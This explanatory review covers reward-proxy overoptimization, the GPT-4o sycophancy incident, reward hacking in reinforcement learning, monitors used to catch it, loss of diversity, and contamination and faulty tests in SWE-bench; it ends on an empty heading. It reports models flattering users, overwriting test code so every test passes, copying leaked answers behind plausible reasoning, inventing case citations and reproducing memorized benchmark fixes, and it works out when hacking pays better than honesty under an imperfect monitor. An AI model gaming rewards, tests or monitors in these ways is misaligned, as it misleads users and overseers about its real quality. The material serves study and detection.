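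Wahi compares three ways to optimize against a proxy: changing the model's weights, selecting among its answers, and revising its prompt. The comparison includes an exact calculation with five possible answers. When the proxy overrates rare bad answers, best-of-$n$ selection first raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10. When the proxy overrates a bad answer that is already common, the true reward falls immediately. The calculation involves no language model, but it shows that optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't always improve the true reward at first.

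A small KL divergence does not prove that a policy is good, but Wahi does derive a limited guarantee from it. If the proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the average gap between them can change by at most

$$2\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

The limit is 0.2 at a divergence of 0.02 and rises to 2 at a divergence of 2. No change can be larger than 2, so the guarantee rules nothing out at divergences of 2 or more, which includes all of Lambert's healthy range for the KL divergence, 2 to 5.

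In Wahi's example of prompt optimization in a deployed system, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects had not changed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI explained the incident briefly on April 29, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and at length on May 2, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

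The reinforcement learning for such updates combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory (information retained from a user's earlier conversations) and included fresher data. OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

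OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual review. The offline evaluations, which included benchmarks for areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared its results with the existing model's. These users seemed to like the new model.

The warning came from a less formal check, in which experienced staff talk with each new model at length before release to judge how it behaves. Some said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not report sycophancy as such, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but none of that work had become a test that a model had to pass before release. The company gave the favorable numbers more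 weight than some testers' unease and released the update.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

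### Known facts and probable causes

OpenAI says plainly that it added the new reward signal, that the numerical results were favorable, that some testers had doubts, and that its release process had no test for sycophancy. It published no scores from the evaluations or the A/B test, so outsiders can't check those results.

OpenAI was much less certain about the cause. Its May account gives an "early assessment" that the changes may together have increased sycophancy. OpenAI believed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its April account, OpenAI had been more confident, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". To establish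 the cause, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the thumbs signal, then without the other changes, and compare the results. Neither account mentions such an experiment.

The explanation is plausible, and a small example shows how changes that pass tests individually can fail when combined. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of quality and immediate approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.8.

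| Weight on approval | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

If two changes each raise the effective weight on approval by 0.1, the honest answer still scores higher after either one alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. Reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely at every step.

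Other preference data could produce the same kind of fault. Wang and colleagues explain that human raters may prefer answers that affirm their own views, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward agreement. Reward models can also learn to favour particular wording. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

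The GPT-4o incident does not confirm the curves of Gao and colleagues, because OpenAI published no record of reward and quality during training, and nobody outside the company can tell whether quality rose before it fell. The fault may also have differed from the one in their experiment, where the proxy imperfectly imitated a gold judge that was right by definition. In ChatGPT, even a perfect prediction of users' clicks could have rewarded flattery, because users can give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer that isn't good. Gao and colleagues name this gap between the labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their experiment. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

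### Why the A/B test could not settle the question

OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The clicks and the side-by-side choices both measure roughly how much a user likes an answer on first reading, and the clicks were also a training reward in the April update. Training had therefore pushed the model toward answers that users immediately approve of before the A/B test measured that same approval and found it.

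That result was likely whether or not the model had improved. Bayes' rule gives the evidence in a favorable test:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{better}\mid\text{favorable})}{\Pr(\text{more flattering}\mid\text{favorable})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{favorable}\mid\text{better})}{\Pr(\text{favorable}\mid\text{more flattering})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{better})}{\Pr(\text{more flattering})}$$

If a better model and a more flattering one each have a 90% chance of a favorable result, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the test leaves the odds unchanged. Testing with more users would not have helped, because it would only have measured approval more precisely. A longer test might have helped, because flattery that pleases users at first may irritate them later. In its April account, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

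An invariance check tests for sycophancy directly. The tester asks a factual question twice, once with the user stating a correct opinion and once with a wrong one, and checks that the facts in the answer stay the same. Wang and colleagues describe two published sycophancy tests, one of which covers mathematics and medical advice. The blindness was therefore incidental by Bajaj's definition, at least for flattery that alters facts. Excessive praise for a bad business plan is harder to test this way because the right answer is a matter of judgment.

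After the incident, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also decided to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, give hands-on testing more weight, offer an optional early trial to users willing to give feedback, and announce even subtle updates. In its April account, OpenAI had said it planned to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction carried heavy weight.

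### Tracking the proxy against an independent measure

These changes mostly apply to a finished model. Developers can detect the problem earlier by comparing the reward with an independent measure while training is under way. Bajaj proposes evaluating human preferences during training for this purpose. (She also describes the gold scores of Gao and colleagues as human preferences, although they came from a reward model.)

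Before training, the developers choose a few hundred prompts and a procedure for judging the answers. For a chat assistant, some prompts should contain a mistaken opinion or a request to approve a bad plan. At regular intervals during training, the current policy answers all the prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and people who can't see those scores also judge them.

The prompts and the judging procedure stay fixed, but the policy has to generate new answers for each evaluation. A fixed reward model always gives the same stored answer the same score, so rescoring old answers would not show how training has changed the policy.

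The developers can then follow two relationships. The first is how much independent quality improves for each additional unit of reward, as in the last column of the first table. This improvement falls from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.1 before the peak, while the proxy score shows no sign of the peak. The second is how the gold score changes with distance $d$. If the best-of-$n$ formula holds, two early measurements are enough to predict the peak. Dividing the gold score by $d$ gives $a - b\,d$, which is 0.6 at a distance of 1 and 0.5 at 1.5, so $b = 0.2$, $a = 0.8$, and the peak is at $d = a/(2b) = 2$. Real measurements are noisy, so the developers would need more points.

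The other relationship is agreement on individual answers. The policy answers each prompt twice, and the developers count how often the reward model and the human judges prefer the same answer. With 200 prompts, agreement might fall from 75% to 58% while mean reward rises. The drop of 17 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 26, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Agreement doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, but it can fall even in a healthy run. As the policy improves, its two answers may become so similar that choosing between them is nearly arbitrary. Developers should therefore also check whether the judges prefer the new answers to those of the initial policy.

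Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a similar comparison for systems that write software. She advises fixing the statistic and the sampling plan in advance, because analysts could otherwise try different ones until the relationship looked stable. If the relationship weakens, the cause may be a loophole in the proxy, a change in the human judges' standards, or work that no longer resembles the sample. She would stop using the proxy to decide which work to accept until someone finds the cause. Raising the required score would be a mistake because it would select even more strongly for whatever the proxy gets wrong.

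There is little evidence yet on how well such monitoring works in practice. Jarmak built a version that compares an evaluator's scores with whether code changes survive for 30 days, but it has never run on live data. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping a training job when an independent evaluation declines. In simulations, this method wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy jobs. The simulated failing jobs followed curves modeled on those of Gao and colleagues, which include a decline, so a method that detects declines should do well on them.

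### The cost and errors of the independent measure

Developers train reward models because human judgment is too expensive, but monitoring a reward model requires far fewer judgments than training one. A set of labels too small to train a reward model can still show that an existing one has gone wrong. Comparing two answers to each of 200 prompts at 10 points in a run takes 2,000 judgments. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 comparisons to train their proxies and found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

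Signals that are easier to obtain than human judgments can help decide when to ask for those judgments. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that a policy's internal activations differed clearly between eight overoptimized answers and eight normal ones. Such a signal takes almost no compute, but someone first has to identify examples of overoptimized answers, and eight is a small sample for building a general detector.

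A more serious objection is that the independent measure will also be wrong. Even the gold model in the experiment scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", the right answer to the riddle. But an imperfect measure can still be useful if its errors differ from the proxy's. Suppose an update lowers quality by 0.2 and raises flattery by 0.5. If the proxy score is the sum of the two, it rises by 0.3 even though quality fell.

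| Measure | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Proxy: quality plus flattery | +0.30 |
| Judge unaffected by flattery | −0.20 |
| Judge half as susceptible as the proxy | +0.05 |

The unaffected judge can make many random mistakes and still reveal the decline, because the mistakes average out over enough answers. The half-susceptible judge would approve the update however many answers it evaluated. Developers choosing an independent measure should therefore check what it has in common with the reward before checking how accurate it is. A second reward model trained on the same users' clicks would be a poor choice, even if it predicted those clicks very well. A program that runs tests is not affected by flattery, but a model can learn to exploit the tests.

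The measure also loses some independence each time developers act on it. If they repeatedly change the training run until the judges' scores improve, they are optimizing against the judges too, though far less intensively than against the reward. Wahi recommends keeping a final set of questions that is not used in these decisions.

OpenAI's testers were an independent measure of this sort because they had not learned their standards from thumbs-up clicks. They produced no score and did not name the problem, but they were right that something was wrong. OpenAI's new rule, which lets such impressions block a release, will also delay some good updates. It is unclear how many, because OpenAI has not said how often testers felt the same unease about models that turned out well.

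## Rewards from automatic checkers: exploited tests and lost diversity

In mathematics and programming, developers can compute rewards with a checker instead of a reward model. But the checker doesn't assess how the model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore earn the same reward.

Training can therefore reinforce faulty reasoning. Suppose a model guesses on a multiple-choice question with five options, and one of its five sampled responses happens to reach the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5. The update makes every token of the correct response more likely, including the tokens of its faulty reasoning.

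Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving the intended result. Some hacks are visible to anyone who reads the model's output. For example, a model asked to write a function may also redefine the code that runs the tests so that every test passes. An implicit hack is much harder to notice. The model takes the answer from a leak in the prompt, or guesses it, and writes reasoning that looks sound, so people who read the output may find nothing wrong.

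### Gradient fingerprints of implicit hacks

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) deliberately created implicit hacks to test ways of detecting them. They disguised the correct answer as a problem ID in the prompts for a set of mathematics problems, and planted a similar leak in a set of programming tasks. A third set, logic questions from a law school admission test, needed no leak because the model could guess among a few choices.

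Training accuracy rose sharply on the mathematics and logic questions, while test accuracy stalled or fluctuated. To measure true accuracy on the leaky tasks, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted an answer only if it was still correct. A model trained on the leaky mathematics problems scored 67.9% when the prompt contained the answer, but its true accuracy was 5.7%. The same model trained on clean prompts reached 48.4%. In programming, the model trained on leaky problems scored 81.9% with the hint, but its true accuracy was 16.2%, compared with 36.5% after clean training.

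Swapping the hint is an excellent check, but it requires knowing where the leak is. The GRIFT detector is meant for leaks that nobody has noticed. It relies on the idea that a model computes differently when it copies an answer than when it works one out, even if the text looks similar.

For each response, GRIFT calculates the gradient $g$ of the loss on that response given its prompt. The full gradient has billions of entries, so GRIFT uses only the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, and only a small set of added weights within them. It then multiplies $g$ by a fixed random matrix $M$, which shortens it while roughly preserving the angles between different gradients, and scales the result to length one:

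$$F = \frac{Mg}{\lVert Mg\rVert}$$

A clustering algorithm divides these fingerprints into two groups. To find out which group contains the hacks, someone reads the 16 responses closest to the center of each. (In the experiments, a strong language model did the reading.) If $d_h$ and $d_s$ are a fingerprint's squared distances from the centers of the hacking group and the sound group, the response gets the score

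$$S = \frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h}+e^{-d_s}}$$

A score above 0.5 means that the response is closer to the hacks.

The researchers compared GRIFT with two other detectors. CoT-Monitor has a large language model read the reasoning and judge whether it shows a hack. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at various points and makes the model answer, because a model that already has the answer can give it without the rest of the reasoning. The table shows approximate F1 scores, which combine the share of hacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

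| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | CoT-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Programming | 80% | 60% | 10% |

In mathematics, GRIFT found hacks from the earliest checkpoints, when TRACE scored at most 53% and CoT-Monitor at most 43%. The comparison slightly favors GRIFT, which had 32 labeled examples while the others had none. Also, the labels treated as correct for the logic questions were another language model's judgments. GRIFT's scores fell once more than 90% of the mathematics responses were hacks, because its clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. A team that first applied GRIFT to a model that was already hacking on nearly every response could therefore get a misleading result.

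GRIFT can also filter training data. The researchers took a model from early in training, sampled responses with correct final answers, discarded the suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. True accuracy in mathematics rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% with TRACE filtering and 32.0% with random selection. In programming it rose from 19.6% to 23.3%, while the other two methods made the model worse. Both GRIFT results are well below the results of clean training, so fixing a known leak is much better than filtering out its effects.

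### A legal model that stopped answering

Some automatic rewards don't check the answer at all. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for sounding like a lawyer:

$$r = 1.0\,c + 0.7\,j + 0.3\,w$$

Here $c$, $j$ and $w$ are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words in the response. Each is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at 3. The prompt included an instruction to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but that final line did not affect the reward.

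The reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training. On 320 test questions, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers account for the whole loss of accuracy, since 65.7% of 10.9% is 7.2%. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under such a reward. But their proof assumes that the answer line doesn't affect the rewarded features, so a long response gets the same reward with or without it. The model gained from omitting the line because the software cut off every response at 256 tokens, while the reward increased with length up to about 308 words. Responses grew to fill the limit, which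 left no room for an answer at the end.

The model may have learned to avoid answering, or it may have run out of space. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell which, and that testing the trained model with a higher length limit would settle the question. Average length would not have given a clear warning during training, because it leveled off at the limit, and Lambert's table lists stable length as healthy. Tracking the share of responses that hit the limit, or the share that contained an answer line, would have revealed the problem early.

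Some of the evidence, including an audit of the citations, comes from a smaller set of 84 questions, where an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. Results on the two sets also conflict about whether the model kept its legal ability. On the smaller set, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the 20.0% is one correct answer out of five. The study used a single random seed.

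The audit extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed an automatic format check. One was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case Bowers v. Hardwick. Rewarding only well-formed citations would therefore not have helped, and Sahoo and Shenk recommend looking up each case in a database. They had also devised a score to flag responses that merely sounded lawyerly. The score depended mostly on length, which the reward also encouraged, so after training it was near its maximum for almost every response and barely distinguished between them.

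### Monitors used during training

Developers who don't know which hack to expect can run a general monitor during training and penalize responses that look suspicious. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on three tasks with known loopholes. In the coding task, the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. In the medical task, it earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the biography-writing task, it could score highly by inventing details.

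The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. One type of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the response. They counted a coding run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if the model had largely stopped answering correctly.

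The accuracy a monitor needs depends on the rewards. In the coding task, passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3 points and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns on average

$$0.1\times 3.5 + 0.9\times 0.5 = 0.8$$

When hacking took hold, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded. After penalties for false alarms, an honest attempt therefore earned on average

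$$0.35\times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1\times 3 = 1.25$$

Honesty pays better in this case, but by the same arithmetic hacking pays better once the monitor's accuracy falls below about 83%.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher initial accuracy. When a monitor's verdict enters the reward, the monitor becomes part of the proxy, so training can optimize against it too.

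Wong and colleagues then tried more sensitive monitors, more capable judges and easier training problems. When using probes, they also dropped suspicious responses from training instead of penalizing them. In the table, "improved" refers to combinations of these adjustments, and each change in hacking rate is relative to training without a monitor.

| Task | Intervention | Hacking | Performance |
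|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Basic probe | Most runs hacked | Slightly below the untrained model |
| Coding | Basic judge | Most runs hacked | Slightly above the untrained model |
| Coding | Easier problems, no monitor | 60% of runs hacked, down from 100% | About 4 points higher than with hard problems |
| Medical | Improved probe | Rate down 22.4 points | Down 1.2 points |
| Medical | Improved judge | Rate down 23.2 points | No loss |
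| Biography | Improved probe | Rate down 9 points | Similar to the basic monitor |
| Biography | Improved judge | Rate down 86.2 points | Similar to the basic monitor |

With either basic coding monitor, the model performed far worse than one trained without the loophole. Increasing the penalty was risky. In the coding setup with the strongest penalty, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only incorrect answers.

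The improved judges are encouraging, but the researchers knew the loopholes and could label every hack. They also tested only one small model, without written reasoning. They conclude that monitoring doesn't replace careful task design. In the coding task, the obvious fix is to run the tests where the model's code can't change them.

### How pass@k shows lost diversity

A checker can also cause harm even when every answer it rewards is correct, because the answers may become more alike. Bajaj calls this mode collapse and considers it another form of evaluation blindness, because metrics that score one answer at a time can't detect it.

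One sign of lost diversity is a fall in pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, the tester samples $n$ answers, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. The result is averaged over all the problems. A simpler formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives estimates that are too low on average. With one correct answer among 64 and $k = 64$, it gives 0.635, although picking all 64 answers always includes the correct one.

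Suppose a test has two problems, and the tester samples 128 answers to each before training and another 128 after. Correct answers rise from 64 to 120 on the easy problem and fall from 4 to 0 on the hard one.

| Measure, averaged over both problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| pass@4 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| pass@64 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

For the hard problem before training, the fraction in the formula is

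$$\frac{64\times63\times62\times61}{128\times127\times126\times125} \approx 0.06$$

so pass@64 was 0.94 for that problem and is now zero. If the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, mean reward is an estimate of pass@1. The reward curve would therefore show only the improvement from 0.27 to 0.47.

GRPO also has little chance to learn the hard problem. If 4 in 128 answers are correct, a group of eight contains no correct answer 78% of the time. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so training on it doesn't make the rare solution more likely. Updates from other problems still change the weights and may make that solution even rarer.

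### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. DeepSeek had seen something similar, but with only one model and two benchmarks. In one of the 2025 paper's experiments, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version on pass@128.

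Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On a set of competition problems, the original model could solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. It also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, although this test covered only two problems. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

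Entropy, the spread of a policy's probabilities, typically falls during reinforcement learning, but this explains only part of the lost diversity. The researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its entropy matched the original model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original. One likely reason is that temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so a solution that training has pushed below the alternatives stays below them.

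A KL penalty didn't preserve diversity either. A run with a penalty weight of 0.001 had a similar pass@1 to a run without the penalty, but a much lower pass@128. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, though the original model still scored higher at large $k$.

Lucky guesses complicate the interpretation. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would solve about 64% of the problems if it had 1,024 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. The programming results support the same conclusion, since a guessed program is very unlikely to pass all its tests.

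*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often fails to extend what a model can solve, and attributes this to the lack of a learning signal when no sampled answer is correct. It argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can overcome this limit. This argument is compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, because they studied existing methods and left open whether more training or better exploration would change the result. The paper proposes a reasonable test, which requires the trained model to solve problems that the original model could not solve with the same large number of samples.

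Whether a fall in pass@256 counts as a failure depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once benefits from higher pass@1 and may never notice the lost solutions. The loss matters more if a program picks the best of many answers, or if developers plan further training that depends on occasional successes.

When each GRPO group has eight answers, the training samples already provide an estimate of pass@8, so logging it takes almost no extra compute. But the losses that Yue and colleagues found often appeared only at much larger $k$. Measuring pass@256 on 500 problems takes at least 128,000 answers, which is practical at a few points in a run but not at every step.

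### Diversity measures after deployment

Deployed systems can also lose diversity while accuracy holds. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a recommendation system that began showing very repetitive content. Its offline accuracy stayed healthy and its click rate was flat, but users viewed less in each session and more of them stopped scrolling. The operators confirmed the problem after one to two weeks by measuring the variety of the recommendations. Pandey gives no detailed measurements from this system.

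Bajaj cites Pandey's work as empirical evidence that accuracy can stay between 0.86 and 0.88 while diversity falls 6.5-fold. Those figures come from a simulation in which Pandey held accuracy nearly constant by design and reduced the number of output categories from 20 to 3. The simulation shows that a diversity measure can detect such a change, but not how often real systems lose diversity without losing accuracy.

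It also has a measurement problem. Pandey reports entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, which requires dividing by the largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of categories. The reported values are possible only if that number is the count of categories still in use. The last column of the table recalculates them with the original 20 categories.

| Week | Categories in use | Accuracy | Diversity score | Reported entropy | Entropy relative to 20 categories |
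|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.965 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.080 | 0.973 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.030 | 0.867 | 0.32 |

The reported entropy was higher in week 4 than in week 1, although 12 of the 20 categories had disappeared.

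## Contaminated and faulty test sets: SWE-bench Verified

Benchmarks can reveal faults that do not show up in loss or reward, as long as the model has not already seen the questions and its answers are graded correctly. Neither condition held for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies widely used to measure coding ability until early 2026.

### How a SWE-bench task is built

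Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software in public. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, which contains the changed code and often new tests.

The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after applying each fix and dropped tasks in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294.

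A model receives the issue and the project's code from before the repair, but not the tests. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if the failing tests now pass and the tests of existing behavior still pass.

This method produces realistic tasks with automatic marking, but it has two weaknesses. Developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular repair, so the tests may reject other repairs that work. The issue, the repair and the tests are also public, and a model trained on a recent copy of the project is trained on the repaired code.

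*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied six widely used benchmarks of this kind. The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, contained over 85% of the projects the benchmarks draw on, and more than half of the repairs remained in the projects' code. A model can therefore learn the answers even if its developer never downloads the benchmark.

OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

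### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

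At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required specific details of the original fix. One task was to improve diagrams of Python code, but its tests failed unless the patch contained a function named `get_annotation`, which was not mentioned in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that was not described in the issue. For one of these tasks, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the model was given a description of only one. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

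The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks outside that group. If no model could pass those 82 tasks without having seen the answers, a model that had not seen them could score at most 83.6% (418 of 500). The best models were already within three points of that limit. From the score alone, developers could not tell whether the models had stopped improving or had already solved nearly all the fair tasks.

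The first sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over 15 turns, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly from a fragment of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the issue and the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and the comment above them word for word. The Claude example is weaker evidence than the other two because the repair deleted those lines, so Claude might have learned them from an older copy of the project without seeing the repair.

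GPT-5 had access to the correct repairs while asking its questions, so it could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The audit shows that models from three companies remembered parts of some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no totals, so the audit doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement.

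### SWE-bench Pro and the independent audits

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which generally require longer changes and come with written requirements as well as an issue. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarized this as about 30% and stopped recommending the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

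If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or at least 14.4% by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete work passes, but the agents found this fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. The remaining passes must come from tasks with other faults, such as strict tests or unclear instructions, where the model guessed the missing details, inferred them from the project's code, or remembered them.

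OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so independent checks are important. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. The audit found that lenient tests were a very common fault. In one case, the tests had been copied from a buggy version of a project, so a correct solution would have failed them.

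In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked only for tests that reject correct work. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. They counted a task as faulty only if both answers were no. On tasks with known labels, the method found 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Many of those labels came from OpenAI's earlier reviews, so the method isn't fully independent of OpenAI's judgments.

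*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive repair. Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, and Reflection AI had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. When an engineer changed a task's instructions, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new instructions alone.

| Audit | Tasks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | At least 59.4% seriously faulty |
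| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Verified | All 500 | 23% with tests that are too strict |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | All 731 | 27.4% broken according to agents, 34.1% according to engineers |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Pro | All 731 | 35% with tests that are too strict |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | All 731 | 66% repaired or removed |

The last figure is so high partly because it includes 228 tasks whose repairs were almost all to the grading files, and many of these tasks may have given correct grades before the repairs. The other audits support OpenAI's claim that faults are common, though they don't agree on which fault matters most.

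Aggarwal and Hu also tested their findings by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only those tests, and 61% passed. Loosening any test will let more patches through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that the flagged tests were rejecting correct patches. But a patch that passes a looser test can still be wrong, and Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges.

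### How two faults can cancel out

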